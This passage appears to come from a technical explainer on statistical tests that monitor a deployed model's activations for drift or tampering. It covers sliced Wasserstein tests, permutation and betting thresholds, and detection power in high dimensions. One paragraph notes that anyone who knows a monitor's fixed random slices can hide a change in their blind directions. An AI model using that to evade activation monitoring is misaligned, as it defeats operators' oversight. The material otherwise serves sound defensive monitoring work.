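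*When is a probability measure determined by infinitely many projections?* (Bélisle, Massé and Ransford, 1997) examined when a subset of the projections is enough, ten years before the single-direction theorem. If a density f has tails that fall off like a power of the distance from the origin, a different density can have the same projections in every direction outside a narrow cone. One such density is f + g, where g is a small ripple whose Fourier transform is zero except in two small balls on opposite sides of the origin. The ripple has total mass zero and dies away faster than any power, so f + g is still a density if g is small enough. The characteristic functions of f and f + g differ only inside the two balls, so the projections match in every direction whose line through the origin misses the balls. This construction fails for a Gaussian f because the ripple cannot die away as fast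 as a Gaussian tail, so f + g would be negative somewhere.

Computers store activations as numbers of limited size, so activations are bounded and satisfy Carleman's condition, though this helps very little in practice. If we cut off f and f + g at a very large radius, the theorem applies and a random projection separates them with probability one. But for directions outside the narrow cone, the projections differ only because of the missing tails, and that difference is too small to detect in any realistic sample.

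### Which choice comes first

Tanguy and colleagues also consider the case where only the reference is fixed in advance, as a finite set of points. They prove that, with probability one, no other distribution matches the reference on more than d random slices. On each slice, every point of a matching distribution must have the same projection as some reference point, which gives one linear equation per slice. The first d equations determine the point, and the next random slice rules it out unless it is a reference point. With d slices or fewer, infinitely many other distributions match.

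The number of slices needed thus depends on what is already fixed when the operator draws them:

| Fixed before the draw | Random slices needed to separate different distributions |
|---|---|
| Both distributions, with the moment condition | 1 |
| Only the reference, a finite set of points | More than d |
| Neither | No finite number is enough |

The result for a finite reference is of limited use to a monitor because it concerns exact matches with the stored vectors, and even an unchanged model produces new activations that differ from them. The monitor has to compare the distributions behind the two samples, and many changes in covariance are still undetectable with 4,097 slices.

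### Consistency and useful power

In *Random projections and goodness-of-fit tests in infinite-dimensional spaces*, Cuesta-Albertos, Fraiman and Ransford used a single random projection to build one- and two-sample tests. The simplest two-sample version projects both samples onto a random direction and runs an ordinary one-dimensional test on the results.

*Central limit theorem for the sliced 1-Wasserstein distance* (Xu and Huang, 2022) defines a test as consistent if, as both samples grow, its power approaches 1 and its false alarm rate settles at or below a chosen level α. If the one-dimensional test is consistent, the single-slice test is also consistent against any fixed change that meets the moment condition, with probability one over the draw of the slice.

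Consistency may be of little use with a limited window size, because random projections of different distributions tend to look alike. *Approximation of projections of random vectors* (2009) studies why random projections of high-dimensional vectors are close to Gaussian when they are chosen independently of the data. One of its conditions limits how much the vectors' lengths vary.

Suppose the reference activations are standard Gaussian vectors with 4,096 coordinates, and after an alteration every coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A histogram of any one coordinate would make the change obvious. But on a random slice, both projections have mean 0 and variance 1, and the lowest moment that differs is the fourth, which is 3 for the Gaussian and typically about 2.9985 for the altered activations. It takes roughly 11 million vectors to reduce the random error in an estimate of kurtosis,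 the standardized fourth moment, to the size of that gap. A consistent single-slice test would detect the alteration given enough vectors, but with a window of 1,000 its power would barely exceed its false alarm rate.

### Fixed slices and fresh slices

The k slices, drawn once, form the rows of a k × d matrix R, and the projection of an activation x is Rx. Any small set of slices leaves blind directions, which are the solutions of Rδ = 0 and form a space of d − k dimensions. If every activation moves by the same such δ, the mean changes but the projected distribution does not, however large δ is and however many activations the monitor collects. A test based on a fixed R is therefore not consistent against all changes.

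A change δ that arises independently of R almost never falls exactly in the space that R maps to zero, since δ would have to be perpendicular to all k slices. The usual guarantees for random matrices rely on the same independence. Under the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, for example, a random projection to a moderate number of dimensions approximately preserves the distances within a finite set of points, as long as the points do not depend on the matrix. Someone who knows the matrix can try to hide a change by choosing one that the matrix maps to zero.

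Training a network can unintentionally have a similar effect. In experiments by Balestriero and LeCun, 16 fresh slices outperformed thousands of fixed ones. The training procedure adjusted the embeddings to reduce the statistic on whichever slices were in use, so with fixed slices it could leave differences in other directions. A monitor's inputs don't normally adapt to its slices, so redrawing the slices should help less in monitoring.

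Redrawing protects a monitor against an unlucky draw. About 8 percent of random slices pick up less than a tenth of the typical projected shift in the mean. An operator who keeps such a slice will be just as insensitive to that shift in every later test. If the operator draws a new slice each day, the chance of two such slices in a row is 0.6 percent.

### Limit theorems

To judge whether a sliced distance is surprisingly large, one needs to know how it varies from sample to sample. For the sliced Wasserstein distance of order 1, Xu and Huang consider the distance between a distribution and a sample of n independent vectors from it. They prove that √n times this distance has a limiting distribution if

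∫₀^∞ √P(‖X‖ > t) dt < ∞,

and that without this condition it does not even stay bounded in probability. The condition is slightly stronger than finite variance. The limit is not Gaussian, and it depends on the distribution of the activations, so no universal table of thresholds exists.

*Distributional Limit Theory for Optimal Transport* (del Barrio, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews a theorem for sliced distances of order p above 1. The theorem requires some regularity of the distribution and finite moments of an order slightly above 2p, or slightly above 4 when p is 2. Under these conditions, the p-th power of the sliced distance, minus its expected value and multiplied by √n, approaches a Gaussian. The Gaussian's variance is positive when the two distributions differ and zero when they are equal. The theorem can therefore help put a margin of error on the size of a known change,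 but it gives no threshold for deciding whether a change has occurred.

The max-sliced distance needs stronger assumptions. For order 1, Xu and Huang prove a limit theorem when the vectors have a finite moment of some order above four. Under the same condition, the expected distance between a sample of n vectors and its source distribution shrinks like n^(−1/2), whatever the dimension. If the vectors have finite moments only up to order three, their bound on the expected distance shrinks like n^(−2/5).

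Del Barrio and colleagues point out that when the distributions differ, the limit for the max-sliced distance need not be Gaussian. For example, if two slices tie for the largest distance, which one gives the maximum in a sample depends on random variation. The statistic then behaves like the larger of two correlated Gaussian variables.

These theorems all hold d fixed while n grows, so they leave open how many activations a monitor needs when d is 4,096.

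## How is the alarm threshold set?

The limit theorems imply that no single table of thresholds for sliced distances works for every distribution. Tran and Schreuder simulated pairs of samples from the same distribution, with 8,000 points in each sample, and found that the distances varied in clearly different ways for a Gaussian, a uniform distribution and a mixture of two Gaussians. A threshold can be derived from an inequality that holds for every distribution, but it is usually so high that the test loses power. The alternative is to estimate the threshold from the two samples being compared.

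### Shuffling the labels

Tran and Schreuder do this with a permutation test. For a window of n vectors and a reference sample of m, with N = n + m, it works as follows:

1. Pool the N vectors, project them onto L random slices, and sort the values on each slice.
2. Compute the sliced distance between the window and the reference sample.
3. Shuffle the labels "window" and "reference" among the N vectors and compute the distance again. Do this B times.
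4. Raise an alarm if the original distance is among the largest 5 percent of the B + 1 distances.

With B = 199, an alarm requires the original distance to be among the top 10 of 200. If nothing has changed, the labels are arbitrary, so the original distance is equally likely to have any rank and lands in the top 10 with probability 10/200, or 5 percent. Ties can only lower this probability. The argument works for any sample size, number of slices and statistic, and assumes only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the pooled vectors is equally probable when nothing has changed.

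To check this, Tran and Schreuder drew 2,000 pairs of samples, each with 50 vectors from the same 60-dimensional Gaussian. The measured false alarm rates were 4.98, 4.84 and 4.96 percent with 25, 50 and 100 slices.

The running time grows like LN(d + log N + B), where the three terms come from projecting, sorting and shuffling. Shuffling changes only the labels, so the pooled values stay sorted and each of the B shuffles needs just one pass through them. With 10,000 reference vectors, a window of 1,000, 100 slices and 4,096 dimensions, projection takes about 4.5 × 10⁹ operations and 199 shuffles add about 2 × 10⁸.

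The 5 percent false alarm rate is an average over random draws of both the reference sample and the window, but a monitor typically keeps one reference sample for months. If that sample is unusual, the false alarm rate can stay above 5 percent until the operator replaces it. Making the reference sample much larger than the window reduces this risk.

### What "minimax optimal" means

Tran and Schreuder also prove how large a change must be for the test to detect it reliably. If all vectors lie in a ball of radius D and n is the size of the smaller sample, the test reaches a chosen power whenever

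SWₚᵖ(P, Q) ≥ C / √min(L, n),

where C depends on D, p, B, the false alarm rate and the chosen power. The minimum appears because too few slices and too few vectors each add error, and the larger error dominates. With 1,000 vectors, raising the number of slices from 100 to 1,000 therefore improves the guarantee, but going much further barely does. For order 1, halving the guaranteed detectable distance takes four times as many vectors and slices. For order 2 it takes sixteen times as many, because the condition applies to the squared distance.

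The constant is so large that, for a ball of radius 1, 1,000 vectors in each sample, 1,000 slices and 199 shuffles, the explicit formula in the proof guarantees 80 percent power only for order-1 sliced distances above about 0.62. The formula covers the worst case, so the test can detect much smaller changes in practice. The formula does not depend on the dimension d, but projection shrinks the sliced distance itself as d grows.

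A test is minimax optimal if no other test with the same false alarm rate can guarantee detection of substantially smaller changes. The comparison uses each test's lowest power over all pairs of distributions separated by at least a given distance. Tran and Schreuder prove that every test has low power on some pairs separated by a constant times n^(-1/2). Their test matches this rate if the number of slices grows in proportion to n.

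"Optimal" here refers only to the rate. In 4,096 dimensions, the constants in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Tran and Schreuder also specify in their published abstract that the test is optimal "with respect to the sliced Wasserstein distance". Kernel tests achieve the same rate with respect to the MMD. Two distributions can be relatively far apart by one distance and close by the other, so neither result shows which test is better at detecting a particular change.

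### How the test compares with kernel tests

Tran and Schreuder compared their test with a projected Wasserstein test and three MMD tests, which used linear, Gaussian and Laplace kernels. The projected Wasserstein test uses half the data to choose a three-dimensional projection and the other half to test for a difference. All tests had a false alarm rate of 5 percent and used samples of equal size.

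| Change | Dimensions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of two coordinates rises from 1 to 2.7 | 60 | Projected Wasserstein best; sliced test close to Gaussian and Laplace MMD |
| Points on a sphere instead of throughout the ball | 5 | Laplace MMD best; sliced test well ahead of Gaussian MMD and projected Wasserstein |
| Images of the digit 6, with 15 percent replaced by 9s | 784 | Sliced test detects the change effectively |
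| Mean of two coordinates rises by 0.6 | 60 | All three MMD tests ahead of the sliced test |

The sliced test did not perform well on the mean shift, which appears in the appendix, despite the abstract's claim that it performed well in every scenario considered. Its power on the mean shift rose steadily with more slices, but more slices also required more computation. MMD with a linear kernel compares only the means of the two samples, so it suits this change but has almost no power against the first two changes in the table. Drift and alteration could both plausibly shift the mean, so an operator would benefit from running a simple comparison of means alongside the sliced test. None of the experiments comes close to 4,096 dimensions.

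### Bootstrap thresholds for the max-sliced distance

A bootstrap estimates chance variation by resampling the observed data, typically with replacement, so some vectors appear more than once and others not at all. In *Two-sample distribution tests in high dimensions via max-sliced Wasserstein distance and bootstrapping*, Hu and Lin (2025) use a bootstrap to set the threshold for the max-sliced distance. They express the distance as the maximum over a large family of differences between sample averages, and use the bootstrap to approximate how big this maximum gets when the two distributions are equal.

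Hu and Lin prove that the test is asymptotically valid, meaning that its false alarm rate approaches the chosen level as the samples grow. At a given window size the rate may exceed that level, whereas the permutation test controls it exactly. But their method also produces simultaneous confidence intervals for the distances between projected distributions, so after an alarm the operator can see which of these distributions changed without running further tests.

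An ordinary bootstrap can give the wrong threshold for distances like these, because they have a kink where the two distributions are equal, as |x| does at zero. Okano and Imaizumi therefore use a rescaled bootstrap, which draws fewer points than the original sample contains. They prove that, for distributions on finitely many points, it gives the correct threshold in the limit of large samples.

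Permutation also works for the max-sliced distance, but the operator has to repeat the search for the best slice after every shuffle. If the operator searches only once, on the original labels, the slice maximizes the original distance but not the shuffled ones, and false alarms become too frequent. The operator can avoid 199 extra searches by choosing the slice on one half of the data and shuffling only the other half, though this leaves fewer vectors for the test.

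### Tokens from the same conversation

Shuffling individual tokens sets the threshold too low, because individual tokens are not exchangeable. A conversation about tax law produces hundreds of related activations, which all fall in the window or all in the reference sample. Shuffling the tokens spreads these activations across both groups, so the shuffled groups resemble each other more than two separate sets of conversations would.

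Correlation between tokens in the same conversation can greatly increase the false alarm rate of a test that shuffles tokens. Suppose each sample has 10,000 tokens from 20 conversations of 500 tokens, and the projected values of two tokens in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the sample mean is then 1 + 499 × 0.1, or about 51, times what it would be for independent tokens, so the 10,000 tokens carry about as much information on the mean as 200 independent ones. A test of means that shuffles tokens and has a nominal false alarm rate of 5 percent would raise a false alarm about 78 percent of the time.

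The remedy is to shuffle whole conversations, so that all tokens in a conversation keep the same label. If the conversations are independent and the operator defines the window by number of conversations, the exact guarantee holds again. The effective n is then closer to the number of conversations than to the number of tokens. Recording more tokens from the same 20 conversations adds little, so it is usually better to store a few tokens from each of many conversations.

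The same problem can occur at a higher level. If one customer's script opens 300 similar conversations, the operator should shuffle customers. Shuffling can't correct for a weekly pattern in requests, so the reference sample has to cover the same days of the week as the window.

Another approach is to set the threshold from the statistic's values on many past windows when the service was known to be unchanged. This preserves the weekly pattern and the dependence between tokens, but it requires a long record. A year of hourly windows gives 8,760 values, and a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent leaves only about nine of them above the threshold.

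### Repeated tests

Testing more layers produces more false alarms. Hourly tests with a 5 percent false alarm rate produce on average 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 false alarms a day for each layer, or about 38 a day for a model with 32 layers.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. Watching 32 layers every hour for a week takes 5,376 tests. To hold the chance of any false alarm during the week to 5 percent, each test must use a level of about 0.00093 percent. The correction is valid however the tests depend on one another, but a permutation test with B shuffles cannot use a level below 1/(B + 1), so each test needs at least 107,519 shuffles.

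Combining the layers into one test is often better. For each of the B + 1 labellings, the operator computes the distance at each layer, divides it by that layer's average over all the labellings, and keeps the largest result. Each shuffle has to use the same labels at every layer. The operator then compares the original maximum with the shuffled maxima, which gives one exact test per hour instead of 32. The shuffled maxima account for the usual similarity between activations in neighbouring layers, whereas Bonferroni's correction treats each layer as an entirely new chance of error.

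Monitoring may also continue indefinitely, with no fixed number of tests to divide by. Later tests could be given ever smaller levels that add up to 5 percent, for example in proportion to 1/t² for the t-th test. But by the thousandth hourly test the level would be about 3 × 10⁻⁸, and only a drastic change could trigger an alarm. Most operators would do better to accept occasional false alarms and choose how often they occur. For example, running hourly tests at a level of 1/720 gives an average of one false alarm a month.

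### Betting against "no change"

Betting tests allow an operator to check the evidence after every new observation without a correction for repeated looks. Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, pair each live observation Y with a reference observation X. A fictitious bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and, before seeing each pair, chooses a function g with values between −1/2 and 1/2 and a stake λ. The pair then changes the bettor's wealth K to

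K × (1 + λ(g(Y) − g(X))).

If X and Y come from the same distribution, g(Y) − g(X) averages zero and the bet is fair. Wealth that starts at 1, changes only through fair bets, and never becomes negative is called a test martingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An operator who raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm over the whole test, however often they check it.

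For a worked example, take one number per conversation, such as the average projection of its activations onto a fixed slice. Let g be 1/2 if this number is above the median of an earlier reference batch and −1/2 if it is below. With a stake of 0.4, the bettor gains 40 percent when only the live value is above the median, loses 40 percent when only the reference value is, and otherwise breaks even. The first five pairs might go as follows:

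| Pair | Live value | Reference value | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above | below | 1.4 | 1.40 |
| 2 | above | above | 1 | 1.40 |
| 3 | below | above | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| 4 | above | below | 1.4 | 1.18 |
| 5 | above | below | 1.4 | 1.65 |

If a change raises the share of live values above the median from 50 to 70 percent, the bettor wins 0.7 × 0.5 = 35 percent of bets and loses 0.3 × 0.5 = 15 percent. The logarithm of the bettor's wealth then grows by an average of 0.35 ln 1.4 + 0.15 ln 0.6, or about 0.041, per pair. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, the alarm comes after roughly 73 pairs.

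A stake of 0.4 is the best choice for this change, but an operator wouldn't know that in advance, so Shekhar and Ramdas adjust the stake after each pair according to past results. The stake starts at zero, can be negative to bet in the opposite direction, and never exceeds half the wealth. They also learn g. In their test for a difference in means, g is a projection onto a direction that moves a little towards the observed difference after every pair, and each update takes about d operations. Their kernel version can detect any kind of change, given a suitable kernel, but it compares each new pair with all the earlier ones, so the total work grows with the square of the number of pairs. For both versions, the bound on the expected number of pairs grows roughly like 1/Δ², where Δ is the size of the change, so halving the change roughly quadruples the bound.

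A fixed stake typically loses wealth over a long period without change, because wins and losses are equally common but a 40 percent loss outweighs a 40 percent gain. In the example, the typical wealth after 1,000 unchanged pairs is about 10⁻¹⁹, and a change that began then would take about 1,130 pairs to detect instead of 73. Shekhar and Ramdas's adaptive stake reduces these losses by staying small while there is no evidence of a change.

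The operator can also reset the wealth to 1 every day, so that Ville's inequality applies to each day separately. An alarm threshold of 20 then limits false alarms to at most one day in 20 on average. Raising the threshold to 600 lowers this limit to one day in 600. In the example, this delays detection from 73 pairs to about 155, provided all 155 arrive within the same day.

To monitor 32 layers, one can run a separate bettor on each and raise an alarm when their average wealth reaches the threshold of 20. The average is also a fair game, however strongly the layers depend on one another, so the 5 percent limit still holds. If only one layer has changed, its bettor's wealth has to reach about 32 × 20 = 640 to raise the alarm, which takes about 157 pairs at the growth rate in the example.

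Betting still requires each bet to be fair given everything observed so far. Betting on successive tokens of the same conversation breaks this rule, because earlier tokens help predict later ones. The example therefore uses one number per conversation. Each pair also uses up one reference conversation, so a stored sample of 10,000 lasts for 10,000 pairs.

Shekhar and Ramdas point out that betting remains valid in some cases where standard permutation tests fail. For example, X and Y may both depend on a common source, as long as swapping them would make no difference when nothing has changed. This suits a check for alteration in which the operator sends each prompt to both the live service and a trusted copy of the model. The bets stay fair until the two systems start to behave differently, even if the prompts vary widely and drift over time.

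### Running averages with different memories

Online change detection replaces separate tests with a statistic that the monitor updates after every observation. Keriven, Garreau and Poli (2018), in *NEWMA*, turn each observation x into a vector Ψ(x) of random features, such as the random Fourier features used to estimate an MMD. The method keeps two running averages of these vectors:

z ← (1 − Λ)z + ΛΨ(x) and z′ ← (1 − λ)z′ + λΨ(x), with λ < Λ.

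Here λ is a forgetting factor, not a stake. The first average discounts old data faster, so it moves first after a sudden change, and the distance between z and z′ grows. The alarm sounds when this distance passes a threshold. Keriven and colleagues prove that taking the difference between the averages amounts to comparing the latest observations with all earlier ones. For instance, Λ = 0.002 and λ = 0.001 compare roughly the latest 700 observations with everything before them.

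The monitor stores no raw activations, which saves memory and helps protect users' privacy. A sliding window of 700 activations with 4,096 coordinates would hold about 2.9 million numbers, while each of the two averages needs only one number per feature. Ordinary random Fourier features also require a stored matrix of random directions, with 4.1 million entries for 1,000 features. Keriven and colleagues reduce this storage with structured random matrices and with an optical device that computes the features by scattering light.

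For a monitor that runs continuously, the natural measure of false alarms is the average time until the first one. Keriven and colleagues derive an expression for this time, but evaluating it requires knowing the distribution of the unchanged data. In practice, they track the running mean and standard deviation of the squared distance between z and z′, and raise an alarm when the current value is several standard deviations above the mean. This rule treats the squared distance as roughly Gaussian and has no exact guarantee.

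The theory behind NEWMA also assumes independent observations, so an operator should again feed it one averaged feature vector per conversation. Gradual drift is harder to handle. If the average feature vector moves by a small amount r with each observation, z lags behind it by about r/Λ and z′ by about r/λ. With the factors above, the gap between z and z′ settles at about 500r, however far the inputs move. An operator who has a reference sample can avoid this by replacing z′ with the fixed average of the reference features.

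## How much power survives in thousands of dimensions?

A threshold limits false alarms, but whether the monitor can detect a change depends on how large the change is after projection, compared with the random difference between two samples from an unchanged model. We can calculate both for a shift in the mean.

### How much of a mean shift reaches a slice

Suppose activations have d independent coordinates with variance 1, and a change moves every activation by the same vector δ, of length s. The squared projections of δ onto d perpendicular axes add up to s². A random slice is equally likely to point in any direction, so the squared projection of δ onto it averages s²/d. For s = 1 and d = 4,096, the typical projected shift is 1/64. The projected activations still have variance 1 on every slice, so the noise doesn't shrink with the shift. *Understanding Learning with Sliced-Wasserstein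 Requires Rethinking Informative Slices* (2024) describes the same effect geometrically, with nearly every random slice becoming almost perpendicular to any fixed direction as the dimension grows.

Now take n reference vectors and a window of n vectors, with averages X̄ and Ȳ. On one slice, the difference between the averages has a random error with variance 2/n, half of it from each sample. As the statistic, use the squared difference averaged over L slices:

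T = (1/L) Σ (θ_ℓ·(X̄ − Ȳ))², summed over ℓ = 1, …, L.

If nothing has changed, T averages 2/n. The shift adds s²/d to this. To see whether the addition stands out, we need the standard deviation of T without a change. For one slice it is √2 × 2/n, or 2.83/n, because the square of a Gaussian variable with mean zero has a standard deviation √2 times its average. Independent noise on each slice would reduce this by a factor of √L. But every slice measures the same vector X̄ − Ȳ, and two random slices have an average squared dot product of 1/d, so some noise is common to all of them. The standard deviation of T is about

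(2.83/n) √(1/L + 1/d).

If the shift is to raise T by z of these standard deviations, we need

n = 2.83 z d √(1/L + 1/d) / s².

For d = 4,096, s = 1 and z = 3, the formula gives the first four rows below.

| Directions used | Vectors needed in each sample |
|---|---|
| 1 random slice | 35,000 |
| 64 random slices | 4,400 |
| 4,096 random slices | 770 |
| Unlimited random slices | 540 |
| The true direction of the shift | 18 |

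The last row assumes the operator already knows the direction of δ. The shift then keeps its full length s. The error has variance 2/n, so the shift reaches three standard deviations when n = 2z²/s² = 18.

The row for unlimited slices doesn't require any slices, because T averaged over all directions is ‖X̄ − Ȳ‖²/d. The operator can measure the distance between the two means instead. *A More Powerful Two-Sample Test in High Dimensions using Random Projection* (Lopes, Jacob and Wainwright, 2011) quotes a power formula for a test of this kind by Chen and Qin, and it gives the same 540.

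These figures are approximate. With many slices, T is roughly Gaussian, and z = 3 means a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate detects the shift about 90 percent of the time. With one slice, T is heavily skewed and detection depends on which slice is drawn, since the shift's squared projection is below average on about two thirds of random slices. The calculation also assumes independent vectors, so for correlated tokens n is closer to the number of conversations. A reference sample much larger than the window would halve every figure in the table.

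A shift of length 1 is small in 4,096 dimensions, because spread evenly it moves each coordinate by only 1/64 of a standard deviation. If every coordinate moves by a tenth of a standard deviation, the shift has length 6.4, and the required number of vectors falls by a factor of 41, to about 850 with one slice and 13 with unlimited slices. Random slices are therefore adequate for detecting a change that noticeably affects most coordinates, but they do badly when a change of ordinary size is confined to a few coordinates.

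### What dimension-free rates leave out

The same dilution affects the sliced Wasserstein distance, despite its dimension-free convergence rate. Nadjahi, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Approximation of the Sliced-Wasserstein Distance Using Concentration of Random Projections*, prove that the squared sliced Wasserstein distance of order 2 splits into two parts:

SW₂²(P, Q) = SW₂²(P̄, Q̄) + ‖m_P − m_Q‖²/d.

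Here m_P and m_Q are the means of P and Q, and P̄ and Q̄ are the same distributions with their means subtracted. If P and Q differ only in their means, only the last term remains, which is the s²/d calculated above.

Tran and Schreuder's power theorem guarantees detection only above a minimum sliced distance, so it has the same hidden dependence on dimension. For order 1, a shift of length s has a sliced distance of about 0.8s/√d, and the smallest distance the theorem guarantees to detect shrinks like n^(−1/2). For a fixed shift, quadrupling d therefore quadruples the sample the theorem requires. *Statistical, Robustness, and Computational Guarantees for Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (2022) likewise calls its convergence rates dimension-free but gives explicit constants that depend on the dimension.

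### Most slices look Gaussian

A mean shift remains a mean shift after projection, but many other changes almost disappear. Diaconis and Freedman (1984) proved in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* that, under suitable conditions, most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian.

For a fixed vector x and a random slice θ, the projected value θ·x follows a bell curve with variance ‖x‖²/d. If the vectors in a sample are nearly perpendicular, their projections onto the same slice behave much like independent draws from such curves. If the vectors also have nearly equal lengths, the curves have nearly the same width, and the projected sample looks Gaussian. Diaconis and Freedman used essentially these conditions, and *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011) proves that they are necessary as well as sufficient.

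If the lengths vary, a typical projection looks like a mixture of bell curves with different widths. In *A Concentration Theorem for Projections*, Dasgupta, Hsu and Verma (2012) prove this for any distribution with mean zero and finite second moments, with an error bound that depends on how unevenly the variance is spread over directions. One of their examples is a distribution on the 1,001 corners of a simplex in 1,000 dimensions. Its projection onto a random plane looks like 1,001 draws from a Gaussian. They also projected images of handwritten 1s, word counts from news articles about Canada, and recordings of the sound "s". Most random projections looked like mixtures of bell curves, although projections onto the directions of greatest variance suggested other structure in the data.

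A typical slice therefore shows two things well, the mean and the distribution of vector lengths. Nadjahi and colleagues turn this into a shortcut for computing the sliced distance without drawing any slices:

SW₂² ≈ (1/d) [‖m_P − m_Q‖² + (√tr Σ_P − √tr Σ_Q)²].

Σ_P and Σ_Q are the covariance matrices, and tr is the trace, which here sums the coordinates' variances. Nadjahi and colleagues prove that the approximation error goes to zero as d grows if the coordinates depend only weakly on one another. This is discouraging for an operator because, under those conditions, the sliced distance reflects little more than a difference in means and a difference in total variance.

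For example, suppose half of the 4,096 coordinates have variance 1.5 and the other half 0.5, and a change swaps the variances of the two halves. Every coordinate's variance triples or falls by two thirds, but the total stays the same. The variance on a random slice typically changes by only about 2 percent. The random error in comparing variances on one slice falls to that size only when each sample has about 8,200 vectors.

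Data with well-separated clusters are an exception. Dasgupta and colleagues show that their bound becomes useless for such data, and that a typical projection can keep the clusters apart. This helps detect a change like the support chatbot's rise from 5 to 40 percent Spanish questions. If the two languages produce clusters of activations 20 units apart, the overall mean moves by 0.35 × 20 = 7 units, which reduces the number of vectors required by a factor of about 49.

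Montanari and Zhou (2024), in *Which exceptional low-dimensional projections of a Gaussian point cloud can be found*, study Gaussian samples whose size is a fixed multiple of the dimension. They find that a typical projection is Gaussian, but that the same points look non-Gaussian in some exceptional directions. A search for the most unusual projection of 10,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions may therefore find structure that arose by chance.

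### Fair comparisons between dimensions

Published experiments can make a test look good or bad in high dimensions, depending on how the change grows with the number of dimensions, d. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with two Gaussians of unit variance, one centred at the origin. In one dimension, the other is centred at 1. In d dimensions, an experimenter could centre it at (1, 0, …, 0) or at (1, 1, …, 1), and earlier studies had done both without justifying the choice. Power fell quickly when only the first coordinate shifted and barely fell when every coordinate did.

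Reddi and colleagues propose holding the Kullback–Leibler divergence constant as the dimension d grows, to make the comparison fair. This divergence is the average evidence, on a logarithmic scale, that one observation from P provides against Q, and it helps determine how hard it is for any test to tell the two apart. For these Gaussians it equals s²/2. The centre (1, 0, …, 0) keeps it at 1/2 in every dimension, while (1, 1, …, 1) raises it to d/2, which makes the problem easier as d grows. The dilution formula implies that, with unlimited slices, the required sample size grows like √d for the first shift and shrinks like 1/√d for the second.

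In their simulations with the fair shift, the power of an MMD test with a Gaussian kernel fell as dimension grew, at every kernel width they tried. Power also fell with dimension when the only change was in the variance of one coordinate, from 1 to 4. With the usual kernel width, the median distance between pairs of points, the squared MMD for the fair shift is about 1/(e(d + 2)), or 0.00009 at d = 4,096. With narrower kernels, it can shrink exponentially with d.

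A test may still detect a shift when the MMD is small, because it only has to distinguish the statistic from the values it takes when nothing has changed. Those values fluctuate by an amount that shrinks like 1/n and also gets smaller as d grows. This is much less than the standard bound on the error in estimating a squared MMD, which shrinks like 1/√n in any dimension. Reducing that bound to 0.00009 would take more than 100 million vectors.

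Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015) prove in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* that, for detecting mean shifts in high dimensions, Gaussian-kernel MMD and the energy distance have the same power as tests that compare only means, provided the kernel is at least as wide as the median rule suggests. They also prove that these tests are asymptotically optimal when the noise is equal in all directions.

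The increase in the table from 18 vectors to 540, a factor of 30, comes from not knowing the direction of the shift, and no general test can avoid it in this setting. The increase from 540 to 4,400, a factor of 8, comes from using only 64 slices. The slice penalty is √(1 + d/L), which falls to 1.4 when L = d. This penalty also explains why MMD beat the sliced test on a mean shift in Tran and Schreuder's experiments, and why adding slices narrowed the gap.

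Experiments in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) fit this account. As the dimension grew, sliced Wasserstein and MMD with fixed settings had trouble separating slightly different distributions, while a classifier trained to distinguish the samples continued to do well. The classifier can learn which coordinates matter, so it can recover part of the factor of 30.

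### Which changes kernel tests detect

For changes other than a mean shift, the number of vectors determines which features of the distribution a kernel test can compare. In *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, Yan and Zhang (2022) work out which moments dominate the power of an MMD test as the dimension d and the sample size grow together. The table gives three of their cases, where the total sample size grows more slowly than the stated power of d.

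| Sample grows more slowly than | Value at d = 4,096 | Differences mainly detected |
|---|---|---|
| d^(1/2) | 64 | Means and total variance |
| d^(3/2) | 262,000 | Means and covariances |
| d^(7/2) | 4 × 10¹² | The first four moments |

The middle column gives only a rough scale, because the theory describes growth rates and doesn't give sharp cut-offs. Still, it shows that realistic windows fall in the range where kernel tests compare little beyond means and covariances. Replacing Gaussian coordinates with +1 and −1, as in the earlier example, changes neither, so a kernel test over the full space would also be poor at detecting that shift.

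These results cover the energy distance and kernels of the form (1 + r²/d)^(−α), where r is the distance between two points. In high dimensions, the sliced Epps–Pulley statistic with unlimited slices has approximately this kernel, with α = 1/2. More slices bring the statistic closer to that limit but can't make it sensitive to moments that the limiting kernel test misses.

Yan and Zhang assume that the variance along any one direction stays bounded as d grows. This rules out data in which a few directions carry most of the variance, which is a real possibility for neural network activations.

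### When a few directions carry most of the variance

The participation ratio measures how many directions effectively carry variance:

PR = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²).

The participation ratio (PR) equals r if r directions have equal variance and the others have none. It equals d only when all d directions have the same variance. In 4,096 dimensions, if the kth-largest variance is 1/k of the largest, the PR is only about 48.

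Repeating the dilution calculation for a general covariance matrix gives, approximately,

n = 2.83 z tr(Σ) √(1/L + 1/PR) / s².

The total variance replaces the d outside the square root, and the participation ratio replaces the d inside it. A low participation ratio can therefore make detection easier or harder, depending on how the total variance changes.

If 64 directions have variance 1 and the remaining 4,032 have none, the total variance and the participation ratio are both 64. With unlimited slices, n falls from 540 to 68. Projection shrinks the noise along with the shift, and the problem behaves as if it had only 64 dimensions.

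If the same total variance of 4,096 is instead concentrated in 64 directions, each has variance 64, and the number of vectors needed rises from 540 to 4,300. A few strong directions now produce nearly all the noise, and averaging over slices doesn't reduce it. Adding slices also helps less, because the 1/L term becomes negligible once L is well above the participation ratio. With 64 slices the monitor needs 6,100 vectors, and using unlimited slices reduces that number by less than a third.

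A squared distance between means adds up the noise from every direction, including directions in which the shift is small. Hotelling's T², a classical test of means, avoids this by measuring the difference relative to the noise:

T² = (n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)) (X̄ − Ȳ)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (X̄ − Ȳ).

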